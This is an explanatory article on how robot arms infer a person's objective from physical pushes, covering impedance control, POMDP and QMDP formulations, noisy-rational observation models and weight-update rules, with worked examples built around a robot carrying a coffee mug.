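# How robots learn a person's objective from physical interaction while planning under uncertainty

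## What must a robot work out when a person pushes it?

Physical human-robot interaction (pHRI) is contact in which a person pushes, pulls, twists or guides a robot, or moves an object with it. Some of this contact is accidental, but much of it is deliberate. When people push a robot because it is doing a task wrongly, the push is evidence of how they want the task done. Research on learning from physical interaction is about how a robot can use that evidence while the task is still under way. It draws on control engineering, which covers how an arm moves under force, and on the theory of planning under uncertainty, which covers how to act when an important fact is unknown.

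*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that we will use throughout. A robot arm is carrying a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person pushes the arm down by hand. The robot must work out how to move during the push and how to move after the person lets go.

### Resist, yield or revise

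The arm can resist the push, treating it like an unexpected load and adding torque to hold the planned path. This is sensible if the plan is right, but here the plan is wrong, so the person has to push against the motors. At the other extreme, the arm can go limp, with its motors supporting only its own weight, so the person has to steer it all the way to the table.

Impedance control lies between these two. Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985), started from the fact that an arm and the thing it touches form one mechanical system, so that a controller which commands only position, or only force, leaves the exchange between them unmanaged. Hogan's remedy was to command a motion together with a rule for how the arm gives way when something pushes it off that motion. The usual rule imitates a spring and damper. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*,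 the journal version of the mug paper, write it in this form:

M × (acceleration error) + B × (velocity error) + K × (position error) = u_h

The errors measure how far the arm has deviated from its planned path, u_h is the person's push, and M, B and K are the inertia, damping and stiffness that the person feels. If the stiffness in the vertical direction is 200 newtons per metre, a steady downward push of 10 newtons lowers the mug by 5 centimetres. When the person lets go, the right-hand side becomes zero, the errors shrink to zero, and the mug rises back 5 centimetres.

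Engineers can lower the arm's stiffness, K, so that a push moves it further, or raise K to keep it closer to its path. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of force-aware robot learning, describes this trade-off. But no value of K solves the mug problem, because K affects only how far the arm departs from its path, not the path itself, so the person must keep pressing until the mug reaches the table.

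In Hogan's design, a supervisor plans the movement and a fast controller carries it out. The supervisor does not use sensor data to change its commands during a movement, so a push changes the arm's motion but not the plan. Hogan called the arm's reaction a "disturbance response", which fits because a disturbance is something to overcome.

Bajcsy and colleagues propose that the robot instead revise its objective, the measure of a good job by which the planner judged the high path best. If a person has to step in, that measure was probably wrong. The robot should correct it, plan again, and carry the mug low for the rest of the trip. The robot still uses impedance control, so the arm yields like a spring, both for safety and so that the person can feel what it is doing, but the spring now pulls the arm toward the new path.

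A robot that revises its objective after a push can apply the correction to the rest of the task. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot which has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second table later in the same task, where nobody has touched the robot. Bending the path is easier, but it lowers the mug only near the place where the person pushed.

All this assumes that the push is deliberate. If someone stumbles against the arm, the contact is not evidence about mugs, and a robot that learned from it would do worse than one that just sprang back. *TATIC* (2026), a paper on inferring intent from physical corrections, reports that modern research on physical human-robot interaction treats corrections as communication, but that many systems still handle contact only with low-level compliance or force control and don't use it to guide the task.

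### Features, weights and reward

To revise an objective, a robot needs it in a form it can change. That form starts with the **state**, x, which consists of the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. The state includes velocities because positions alone do not determine where the arm will be a moment later. The robot's action, u_r, is the set of torques its motors apply. The person's action, u_h, is the set of torques the push produces at the same joints. These torques add, so the next state depends on u_r + u_h.

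A **feature** is a measurable property of the motion, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the mug, useful features include how short the path is and how close the mug is to the table. Each feature has a **weight** that measures how much it matters, and the list of weights is the objective, θ. The sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, is the task part of the **reward**, which the robot tries to maximize.

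Suppose the straight, high path scores 0.9 for shortness and 0.2 for closeness to the table, while a lower, longer path scores 0.7 and 0.8. If shortness has a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of 0, the high path has the higher total, 0.9 to 0.7. If both weights are 1, the low path has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.1. The order flips when the weight on closeness is one third. The arm, the mug and the table are the same in both cases, so a robot with the wrong weight can choose the wrong path even if it executes its plan perfectly.

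Bajcsy and colleagues add a charge for the person's effort. The full reward is:

r(x, u_r, u_h; θ) = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ is the list of features, the dot stands for the weighted sum, and λ is a positive constant that sets how heavily pushing is penalized. The penalty grows with the square of the push, so pushing twice as hard quadruples it. The effort term could have been another feature, but Losey and colleagues write it separately to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

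The formula assumes that a person's preferences can be written as a weighted sum of features, and that a designer has already supplied the relevant features. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights can express it.

### Planning when the objective is known

If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary planning problem called a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A solution is a **policy**, a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the largest expected total reward, usually with a discount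 factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

The **Q-value** of an action is the total reward expected from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose ten steps remain and the only feature that counts is closeness to the table, with a weight of 1. Each step with the mug high earns 0.2, each step with it low earns 0.8, and the one step spent lowering it earns 0.1. Without discounting, lowering the mug now is worth 0.1 plus nine steps at 0.8, or 7.3. Keeping it high now is worth 0.2 for this step, 0.1 for lowering it on the next, and 0.8 for each of the remaining eight, or 6.7. This is more than the 2.0 earned by keeping the mug high for all ten steps, because the optimal action at the next step is to lower it. Waiting one step to lower the mug therefore reduces the total reward by 0.6.

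Q-values depend on θ. For a person who cares only about a short path, staying high has a larger Q-value than lowering the arm. A push therefore gives the robot information about θ, because people tend to push towards actions that are good by their own objective. The next section turns that tendency into a probability for each possible push.

### The hidden objective

The robot does not know θ, the parameters of the person's objective. Two people may want the same mug carried differently, and one person may want different things on different days. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treat the objective as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a **partially observable Markov decision process** (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker's observations give only partial information about the state.

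| Part | Symbol | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| State | s = (x, θ) | Joint positions and velocities, together with the weights in the person's mind |
| Robot's action | u_r | Motor torques |
| Observation | u_h | Torques from the person's hand |
| Transition | T | The physics of the arm; θ stays constant |
| Observation model | O | How probable each push is under each objective |
| Reward | r | Weighted features, minus the charge for the person's effort |
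| Discount factor | γ | How much later rewards count |

Joint sensors supply x, so the robot is uncertain only about θ. It represents this uncertainty as a **belief**, b(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible objective. In one simulation by Losey and colleagues, θ is 1 if the person wants the cup near the table and 0 if the person does not mind, and the robot starts with a probability of only 0.1 that θ is 1. After a push, the robot uses Bayes' rule to multiply each probability by the chance of that push under that objective, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a downward push is nine times as likely from someone who wants the cup low as from someone who does not mind, one such push raises the probability that θ is 1 from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9.

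A robot that treats contact as a disturbance in effect assumes that any given push is equally likely under every objective. Bayes' rule then leaves its belief about the objective unchanged, however hard or often the person pushes.

Kaelbling and colleagues explain that good action depends on how uncertain an agent is as well as on its best guess, which is why the robot keeps a whole distribution over objectives and not just the most probable one. The same objective is the favourite at odds of 51 to 49 and at 99 to 1, but the two cases may call for different motions. At 51 to 49, a middling height for the mug may be the prudent choice. The distribution also saves memory because, once the robot has computed it properly, the record of past pushes adds no information.

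Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action in a POMDP does both. An arm following the optimal policy might lower the mug slightly and detect whether the person stops pressing. The policy would balance the information gained from that movement against its effect on the task.

### An observation that moves the arm

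In a textbook POMDP, an observation is something like a sensor reading. A robot may learn where it is from a camera image, but taking the image does not move the robot. In the mug problem, the push that gives the robot information also moves the arm, because u_h enters the dynamics, and it lowers the reward through the effort penalty.

A planner that predicts the person's pushes can rely on them in unwelcome ways. If it is uncertain about the right height, it might keep the mug high because it predicts that the person will pull it down if necessary. The penalty λ‖u_h‖² discourages such a plan, but the planner may still choose it if λ is small enough.

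Bajcsy and colleagues want a stricter rule, under which the robot does not rely on the person to move it and considers u_h only for the information it carries. The POMDP as written does not impose this rule. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that its solution would have the robot anticipate future pushes and choose its own torques accordingly. Their approximation prevents this reliance by planning each motion as though the robot were alone. This saves computation, and it also builds in a judgement about who should do the work, which the reward expresses only as a penalty. A robot with a more exact solver would not necessarily collaborate better, at least if λ were badly chosen.

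The formulation also assumes that the person's pushes follow a fixed, known probability rule, but a real person may push differently after realising that the robot learns. Losey and colleagues note that the most general version of the problem is a game in which the person and the robot reason about each other.

### Learning during the task

The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than this research. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of **inverse reinforcement learning** as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person usually demonstrates the whole task, perhaps by leading the limp arm from cabinet to table, and an algorithm afterwards looks for the weights that best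 explain the demonstration.

A person's actions rarely identify a single objective. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same optimal policy. Doubling every weight in the reward leaves the best path unchanged. Setting every weight to zero makes all paths equally good, so any demonstration counts as optimal. In a less trivial case, a person who carries a mug low may be protecting the mug or keeping hot coffee away from someone's face.

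The ambiguity matters less if the robot only has to perform well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This result is useful for a robot repeating the demonstrated task, but less so for one that must apply what it has learned in a new setting, where protecting the mug and protecting the face may call for different paths.

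A push during the task gives the robot much less evidence than a demonstration of the whole route, because it acts only for a moment at one place. The robot has to work out what the push implies for the rest of the route. It also has less time to learn. Earlier methods could learn from corrections too, but they used them to improve the next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues want the robot to apply each correction during the current attempt, so that the mug it is already carrying arrives safely. An advantage of this is that the person sees the revised motion at once and can push again if it is still wrong.

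Unlike a demonstration, a push is also a comparison. It indicates that the new motion is better than the one it replaced, though it may not be the motion the person would like best. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies this idea to 876 corrections from 120 people. It turns each correction into statements that one piece of behaviour is preferable to another, using both the correction itself and the robot's motion before the person stepped in. Comparing the corrected motion with the plan it replaced was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. The motion before the intervention was more useful for predicting when people would correct the robot.

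The timing of a push is therefore informative too. The POMDP can use it because not pushing, u_h = 0, is also an observation. The update that Losey and colleagues run on their robot arm changes nothing when u_h is zero, so it does not learn from the behavior that the person was content not to correct.

Earlier work on shared autonomy, where a person's input and a robot's assistance jointly determine the motion, did infer objectives during the task. The robot learned which goal position the person was steering towards, and this goal was the only unknown part of the objective. Learning general weights is harder, because the robot must work out how every stretch of the route would change under each setting of θ.

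### Why the exact answer is out of reach

An exact solution would give the best torque for every arm state and every belief. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that fully observed problems can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. When the state is only partly observed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists for such problems. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not by itself prove that carrying a mug is hard.

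A seven-joint arm has too many states for exact planning. Its state includes seven positions and seven velocities, plus one number for each unknown weight in θ. Dividing each of the fourteen joint quantities into just ten levels gives 100 trillion arm states, even without θ. Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about fifteen states and fifteen observations. In their survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) report that exact offline methods are useful for problems with up to a few dozen states.

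A robot that plans only from the present moment doesn't have to cover every state, but it must still consider each action, each push that might follow, each action after that, and so on. With three torque levels per joint, a seven-joint arm has 2,187 possible actions. If the person's push is described just as coarsely, one step has about 4.8 million combinations of action and push, and two steps have about 23 trillion.

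Modern solvers approximate the answer by sampling a small part of this tree, and they have improved a great deal. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) runs the whole computation on a graphics processor and finds near-optimal policies at least 20 times more efficiently than the leading parallel solver on large problems. It handles continuous actions by choosing a fixed set of samples in advance, which doesn't suit seven continuously varying torques well. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) still describes high-dimensional continuous actions as a substantial challenge.

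*Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the arm in question. It tested an approximate solver on simulated seven-joint arms, in problems with 13 to 35 state dimensions. In a task that required scanning for obstacles before reaching a target, the better version of the solver succeeded in 80% of runs and took 4.6 seconds per planning call. In a harder shelf-clearing task, it succeeded in 70% and took 8.9 seconds. The best competing planner succeeded in 27% and 10%. These results are impressive for planning, but the solver is too slow for physical contact. The carrying motions in Bajcsy and colleagues' user study lasted 15 seconds, so one 4.6-second call would take up almost a third of the task while the person kept pushing. The solver is in Python, and faster code would reduce the delay. But the hidden quantities in these tests were things like obstacle positions,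 and none of the arms had to predict a person whose next push depends on an unknown objective.

Losey and colleagues need answers within milliseconds to seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote down the POMDP to define the best response, so that methods that need less computation could be justified and compared against it. They say they did not intend to give it to a standard solver. Their own method plans as if θ will become known at the next step, which is the QMDP approximation. It also keeps only the most probable θ instead of the full belief, and computes one trajectory at a time instead of the complete policy an exact solution would give.

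## How can a push be read as evidence of what the person wants?

For the POMDP's observation model, which gives the probability of each push under each objective, Bajcsy and colleagues use this formula:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, the robot divides the right-hand side by the **normaliser**, the total of that side over every push the person could have made. The Q-value depends on u_r + u_h, the combined torque of the motors and the hand. A push is therefore probable when it leaves the arm doing something good by the person's objective.

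### A roughly rational person

This model treats people as "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose good pushes, sometimes choose poor ones, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the earlier ten-step example, lowering the mug at once was worth 7.3 and waiting a step was worth 6.7. If those were the only options, a person who wanted the mug low would push it down at once with 65% probability, because e^0.6 is about 1.82 and 1.82/2.82 is 0.65. If the gap were 3 instead of 0.6, the probability would be 95%. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) describes the same pattern in demonstrations, where behaviour is more predictable when the stakes are high and more random when the choices have similar value.

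*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a number β to describe how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person pushes at random, and as β grows their pushes approach optimal. In the notation used here, β multiplies the Q-value, and the formula above assumes β = 1. Engineers usually fix β, though a robot can also estimate it during the task. Bobu and colleagues point out that doubling every weight and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the size of the weights doesn't separate how much the person cares from how accurately they push.

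The model assumes that the person knows what they want and what the motors are about to do, since the push has to complement the motors' torque. Its Q-value also assumes that everything after the current step goes optimally, as though the robot will know θ from then on. Someone who expects the arm to spring back has reason to push harder and for longer than the model predicts. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, adds that people who know a robot is learning from them deliberately depart from the model by simplifying and exaggerating. The model also treats errors as random, so if a person habitually pulls the arm towards their own body because that is easier, the robot will mistake the habit for a preference.

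### Two pushes through Bayes' rule

Suppose the robot considers only two objectives, that the person wants the mug near the table or that the person does not mind how high it is, and gives the first a probability of 0.1. The person can only push down or do nothing. Suppose pushing down raises the Q-value by 1.39 under the first objective and lowers it by 1.39 under the second, because the detour makes the path longer. The model then gives the push a probability of 0.8 under the first objective and 0.2 under the second, so the push is four times as likely if the person wants the mug near the table.

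| | Wants it low | Does not mind |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the push | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the push | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Belief after one push | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Belief after a second such push | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds that the person wants the mug low start at 1 to 9, and each push multiplies them by four, so they are 4 to 9 after the first push and 16 to 9 after the second.

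These numbers can change the robot's plan. In the earlier comparison of a high path and a low one, the low path had the higher reward when closeness to the table had more than a third of the weight of shortness. If closeness has a weight of 1 under the first objective and 0 under the second, its average weight is 0.31 after one push and 0.64 after two. A robot that chose between those two paths by their average reward would keep the mug high after the first push and lower it after the second.

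Multiplying by four again is correct only if the two pushes are independent once the objective is fixed, and successive sensor readings of a single shove are not independent in this way. If a shove lasts ten time steps and the robot counts each as a separate push with a ratio of four, the odds rise from 1:9 to more than 100,000:1.

Pushes can also depend on each other. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries between them. The person can correct only one arm at a time. Moving one arm away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag, so the person has to move the second arm as well. A robot that interprets the first push alone wrongly learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues' robot instead scores the whole sequence of pushes so far,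 adding up the reward of each intermediate path and subtracting the total effort. In their experiments, people conveyed their objectives better to this robot than to one that learned from each push separately.

### Why the Q-value is too slow

The Bayes example took the Q-values as given, but a real robot would have to compute them. For each one, it must find the best way to finish the task under the objective in question, starting from the state the push leads to. To compute the normaliser, it must do the same for every push the person could have made but didn't.

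Suppose the robot tests eleven values for each of two weights, which gives 121 objectives, and describes a push as coarsely as before, with 2,187 possibilities. To interpret one push, it must then compute about 265,000 Q-values. At a millisecond each, this would take more than four minutes, far longer than the 15-second carrying task. Dragan reports a workable approximation to the sum over future motions when the only unknown is which goal the person is reaching for, but there is no comparable shortcut for general weights.

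Bajcsy and colleagues therefore infer from the push what path the person wants, and evaluate that path rather than the push itself.

### From a push to a path

The first step is to turn the push into an **intended trajectory**, ξ_h, by bending the robot's planned trajectory, ξ_r:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

U_h contains the person's push at the current moment and zeros at all other moments. The positive number μ sets how far a given push bends the path. The matrix A sets the shape of the bend by linking each point on the path to its neighbours.

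In a plan with seven points, where the first and last are fixed and A measures changes in velocity along the path, a push that lowers the middle point by 6 centimetres also lowers the points on either side by 4 centimetres and the next ones out by 2. If A were the identity matrix, which links no points, only the middle point would drop and the path would have a spike. Bajcsy and colleagues used an A based on acceleration, which gives a smoother curve, while Losey and colleagues used velocity.

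Losey and O'Malley (2017) introduced the method in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, where they used it to change the robot's plan directly. Their robot bent a stretch of its future path and then rejoined the original one. They required the motor force to be continuous where the bend begins and ends, so the person would not feel a jolt. People using a haptic device, a motorised handle that pushes back, exerted less force and moved better with this method than with impedance control alone.

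In the later work, the robot treats the bent path only as evidence of what the person wants. Losey and colleagues compared this approach with adopting the bent path itself, in a simulation where a person wanted coffee kept away from a laptop. The robot that learned from the bent paths could follow the preferred route by itself after four corrections. The robot that adopted each bent path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

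The second step is to score the intended trajectory. Let Φ(ξ) be the list of features added up along a path ξ. The new observation model is:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The first term is the reward of ξ_h, the path the person seems to want. The second penalises the distance between ξ_h and the robot's plan. This distance is a proxy for the person's effort, since a harder push bends the path further. The robot sums the features along ξ_h once, and can then score any θ with a few multiplications and no planning.

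The saving depends on an assumption about what the person intended. A downward push halfway along the route gives little evidence of where the person wants the mug 20 centimetres later. The designer's choice of A determines the rest of the path, and the robot then learns from the whole path. Bajcsy and colleagues left learning the right A to future work.

### From a path to new weights

The new model still needs a normaliser, now a total over every path the person could have wanted. For complete demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues approximated such a total with 1,500 sample paths, each of them the best path for a random set of weights. They had time because the robot learned after the demonstration was over. During a push, Bajcsy and colleagues use **Laplace's method**, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic around one point, so that the total becomes the area under a bell curve and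 has a known formula. They choose the robot's own plan, ξ_r, as that point. The distance penalty is zero there, so the height of the curve is exp(θ·Φ(ξ_r)). Dividing by this height gives:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The probability now depends on how much better the intended path is than the plan.

The last ingredient is a **prior**, the robot's belief before any push. Bajcsy and colleagues use a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the initial weights θ̂⁰:

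P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α)

A large α means that the initial weights may be far from the truth. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the prior by the probability of each intended path, treating the pushes as independent. It then looks for the single most probable θ, the **maximum a posteriori** (MAP) estimate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The distance penalty does not contain θ, so it drops out and leaves this quantity to maximise:

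Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

Here Σ adds up the pushes so far. The slope of this expression is zero where (θ − θ̂⁰)/α equals the summed change in features. The best θ is therefore the initial weights plus α times that sum, and the robot can add the contributions one push at a time:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The weight on a feature goes up if the intended path has more of that feature than the plan, and down if it has less. The prior's α becomes the learning rate, which sets how far one push moves the weights.

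Suppose the robot gives closeness to the table a weight of 0 and keeping the cup upright a weight of 1. A person pushes the arm down, which raises total closeness by 0.6 but tilts the cup a little and lowers total uprightness by 0.1. With α = 0.5, the new weights are:

(0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, −0.1) = (0.3, 0.95)

Under the old weights, the person's path scored 0.1 less than the robot's plan. Under the new weights, it scores 0.085 more (0.3 × 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.085), so the robot now ranks the two paths as the person does. The update also slightly lowered the weight on avoiding coffee spills, which the person probably did not intend. Updating only the weight of the feature that changed most would avoid this.

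The robot then replans with the new weights. Losey and colleagues always replan the entire path from start to goal, including the part the arm has already covered. If each new plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would never be off its path, and the person would feel no resistance from which to judge the robot's new plan.

### The same rule from other starting points

Researchers had reached the same rule without the noisy-rational model. In **coactive learning**, a system proposes something, a person returns a slightly better version, and the system adjusts its weights to prefer that version. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, derive the rule by assuming only that the corrected path has a higher reward than the original, then moving the weights in the direction that most quickly widens the gap between the two rewards.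 Bajcsy and colleagues' rule would be exactly the coactive one if ξ_h were the planned path with a single point moved.

**Maximum margin planning** learns from demonstrations by looking for weights under which the demonstrated path scores better than the alternatives by a margin. The full method uses a loss function to require a wider margin over paths that differ more from the demonstration. If the robot treats ξ_h as a new demonstration and leaves out the loss function, the method's step-by-step version gives the same update.

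This agreement means the rule is sensible even if people are not noisily rational, as long as they push towards something better. It also means that good results with the rule are weak evidence for the noisy-rational model.

### What the Laplace step drops

The formula after the Laplace step keeps only the height of the bell curve. Levine and Koltun's full calculation for demonstrations also includes the slope and curvature of the reward. The slope at ξ_r is zero under the robot's current weights, because the robot chose ξ_r as the best path, but it is generally not zero under other weights. The omitted factors therefore depend on θ and can affect which θ is most probable.

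For example, suppose a person lowers the mug by d, measured in tens of centimetres, and gains w × d but loses d² to effort. Someone with w = 1 does best by lowering the mug 5 centimetres, and someone with w = 4 by lowering it 20. Now the robot observes a push of 5 centimetres. The full formula makes this push about a tenth as likely from the person with w = 4 as from the person with w = 1, because someone who cared that much would have pushed further. The shortened formula makes it 4.5 times as likely from the person with w = 4. It lacks a factor of exp(−w²/4), so any downward push favours the largest w available, and only the prior limits the estimate.

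The missing factor also explains why the robot learns nothing when nobody pushes. Under the full formula, a person who leaves the mug alone probably has a small w, but with the shortened formula, the robot updates its estimate of w only when the features change.

In practice the person makes up for much of this. A gentle push changes the features, and therefore the weights, only a little, and the person stops pushing once the robot's new path is good enough. The factor should matter less when effort is a heavy burden compared with the gains at stake, but it matters more when the robot has to judge the strength of a preference from one or two pushes.

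Li and colleagues instead normalise by the value of the best corrections the person could have made under each θ, which restores the missing factor exactly in the mug example. Finding those corrections is hard because the robot must search over when a person would push as well as how. They therefore run the search in advance for a sample of objectives and store the results, which depend on the robot's initial plan.

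### One estimate instead of a belief

Bajcsy and colleagues keep only the MAP estimate because θ is continuous and their observation model is not Gaussian, so tracking a full belief takes a lot of computation. But under the shortened formula, a full belief would add very little. Multiplying the Gaussian prior by exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))) gives another Gaussian, centred on the new estimate and with the same width as the prior, so the robot would never become more certain, however many times the person pushed. The Laplace step dropped the factor that would have narrowed the belief.

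A robot also doesn't need the Gaussian's width to rank paths by their average reward. The reward is a weighted sum, so the average weights are enough, and a Gaussian's average is the same as its most probable value.

Tracking uncertainty can also help a robot decide what to do after a push. In an example from Losey and O'Malley, a person pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop that sits near a table. The push also moves the coffee away from the table, so the robot learns to avoid both, though the person may not mind it crossing the table. A robot with a single estimate can't represent one lesson as more certain than the other, but one that tracked its uncertainty could be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table. It could then seek a correction that shows whether the person wants it to avoid the table, or stay clear of the table if no more corrections are coming.

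Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. It replaces the learning rate α with a matrix K, so that weights the robot is unsure of can move further than weights it is surer of, and it keeps a record of the remaining uncertainty. This method assumes more about people than the update rule above, which requires only that a correction improve the path. The filter treats each correction as a noisy attempt at the best possible path. The robot must also work out how the features of the best path would change with each weight. The filter can calculate its new uncertainty before the person gives the correction, so a push that contradicts the last one narrows the belief as much as one that agrees with it.

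Losey and colleagues measured how much their shortcuts reduced performance in a small simulation, with a point robot on a plane and only two possible objectives. They compared their method with a QMDP solution that kept the full belief, and measured regret, the reward lost compared with acting optimally for the person's true objective. When the simulated person followed the noisy-rational model, normalised regret was 0.62 for their method and 0.55 for the full QMDP. Both did far better than impedance control without learning, and the researchers call the difference between the two negligible next to that improvement. However, the test is easy because, with a single unknown weight, the robot cannot confuse the laptop with the table.

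### Preferences about timing

The method has no good way to learn that a person is happy with the route but wants the robot to hurry up or slow down. Losey and O'Malley designed the deformation on the assumption that the plan's overall timing was correct, so a push can change the arm's speed locally but not the total time for the task.

If a person pushes the arm forwards along its path to make it go faster, the robot misreads the push. In the seven-point example, the middle point moves 6 centimetres ahead, its neighbours 4 and the next points 2, while the first and last stay where they are. The robot therefore infers an intended trajectory that is faster in the first half, slower in the second, and reaches the goal at the original time. It compares the features of this trajectory with those of its plan and learns from a preference the person did not have. Adding a feature for speed would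 not help, because the inferred trajectory still arrives no earlier. Bajcsy and colleagues say that timing would need another way of inferring the intended trajectory, or a return to full policies, which would bring back the heavy computation of Q-values.

### Measuring the push

So far we have treated u_h as known, but the robot has to measure or estimate it. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) reviews how robots do this. The direct way is to put force and torque sensors at the hand or in the joints. Without such sensors, a robot can estimate the force from its motor currents, which indicate how much torque the motors deliver. It compares this torque with the torque its motion should require, given the weight of the arm and the mug, and attributes the difference, called the torque residual, to contact.

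A wrist sensor does not register a push on the elbow. Residuals can reveal contact anywhere on the arm, but every error in the robot's model of itself looks like a push. If the mug holds 300 grams more coffee than the robot's model includes, the extra coffee pulls down with about 3 newtons, similar to a light push. The update rule would then increase the weight on table closeness at every time step, even though nobody is touching the arm. The robot could ignore forces below some threshold, but it would also miss gentle corrections.

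Even a perfect sensor cannot distinguish a person's push from other contact, because a mug scraping against a cabinet can produce the same torques as a person's hand. Cardona and colleagues list separating intent from such disturbances among the main practical problems of force sensing, along with noise, bias and the sudden changes when contact begins or ends. They also note that force is a late signal, because the robot can detect it only after the person has started making an effort.

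Other sensors can help. Cameras can follow the person's posture, eye trackers can show which object the person is looking at, and electrodes on the skin can detect muscle activity before it produces any force. But people block the camera's view when they stand close to the robot, eye trackers need calibration, and muscle signals vary between people and degrade with sweat and fatigue. Cardona and colleagues report that combining vision with force and touch reduces false triggers in tasks such as guiding a robot by hand. They suggest using the early signals to form an expectation and the force to confirm it.

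A push is weaker evidence of what the person wants if it may have been an accident, and Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Suppose there is an even chance that the push in the earlier example, which was four times likelier from someone who wanted the mug low, was an accident, and that an accident would press the arm down half the time, whatever the person wants. The probability of a downward push is then 0.65 if the person wants the mug low and 0.35 if not, so the robot's belief that the person wants it low rises from 0.1 to only 0.17. If a camera shows the person's hand deliberately pressing on the arm, the robot can rule out an accident, and the same push raises the belief to 0.31.

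## What does the QMDP approximation assume, and when does it fail?

After a push changes the robot's belief about θ, the robot has to choose its next torques. QMDP simplifies that choice by assuming the robot will know θ exactly from the next step onwards.

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, when existing techniques could not find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. The method is called QMDP because it takes its Q-values from the fully observed problem, which is a Markov decision process (MDP). QMDP and several other simple methods found near-optimal policies for some extremely small problems, but none solved a slightly larger and noisier problem based on robot navigation.

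### Averaging Q-values over objectives

For a robot arm in state x with belief b, Losey and colleagues write the QMDP score of a torque u_r as:

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

The Q inside the integral is the ordinary Q-value for a known objective. The integral averages it over all objectives, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each, and the robot applies the torque with the highest average.

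In the ten-step mug example, a person who wants the mug low values lowering it now at 7.3 and keeping it high for one more step at 6.7. Suppose a person who does not mind the height values these actions at 8.4 and 9.0, because lowering the mug makes the path longer. The two pushes in the earlier Bayes example raised the probability that the person wants the mug low from 0.1 to 0.31 and then to 0.64.

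| | Keep high | Lower now |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value if the person wants it low | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Q-value if the person does not mind | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| QMDP score after one push | 8.29 | 8.06 |
| QMDP score after two pushes | 7.53 | 7.70 |

The robot keeps the mug high after one push and lowers it after two, without having to decide which objective is true or predict the second push.

The QMDP approximation splits the POMDP into two steps. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the pushes that have already happened, and then chooses a torque based on that belief, without accounting for how the belief might change. A full solution can't separate these steps, because the value of a torque depends on what the robot might learn after applying it.

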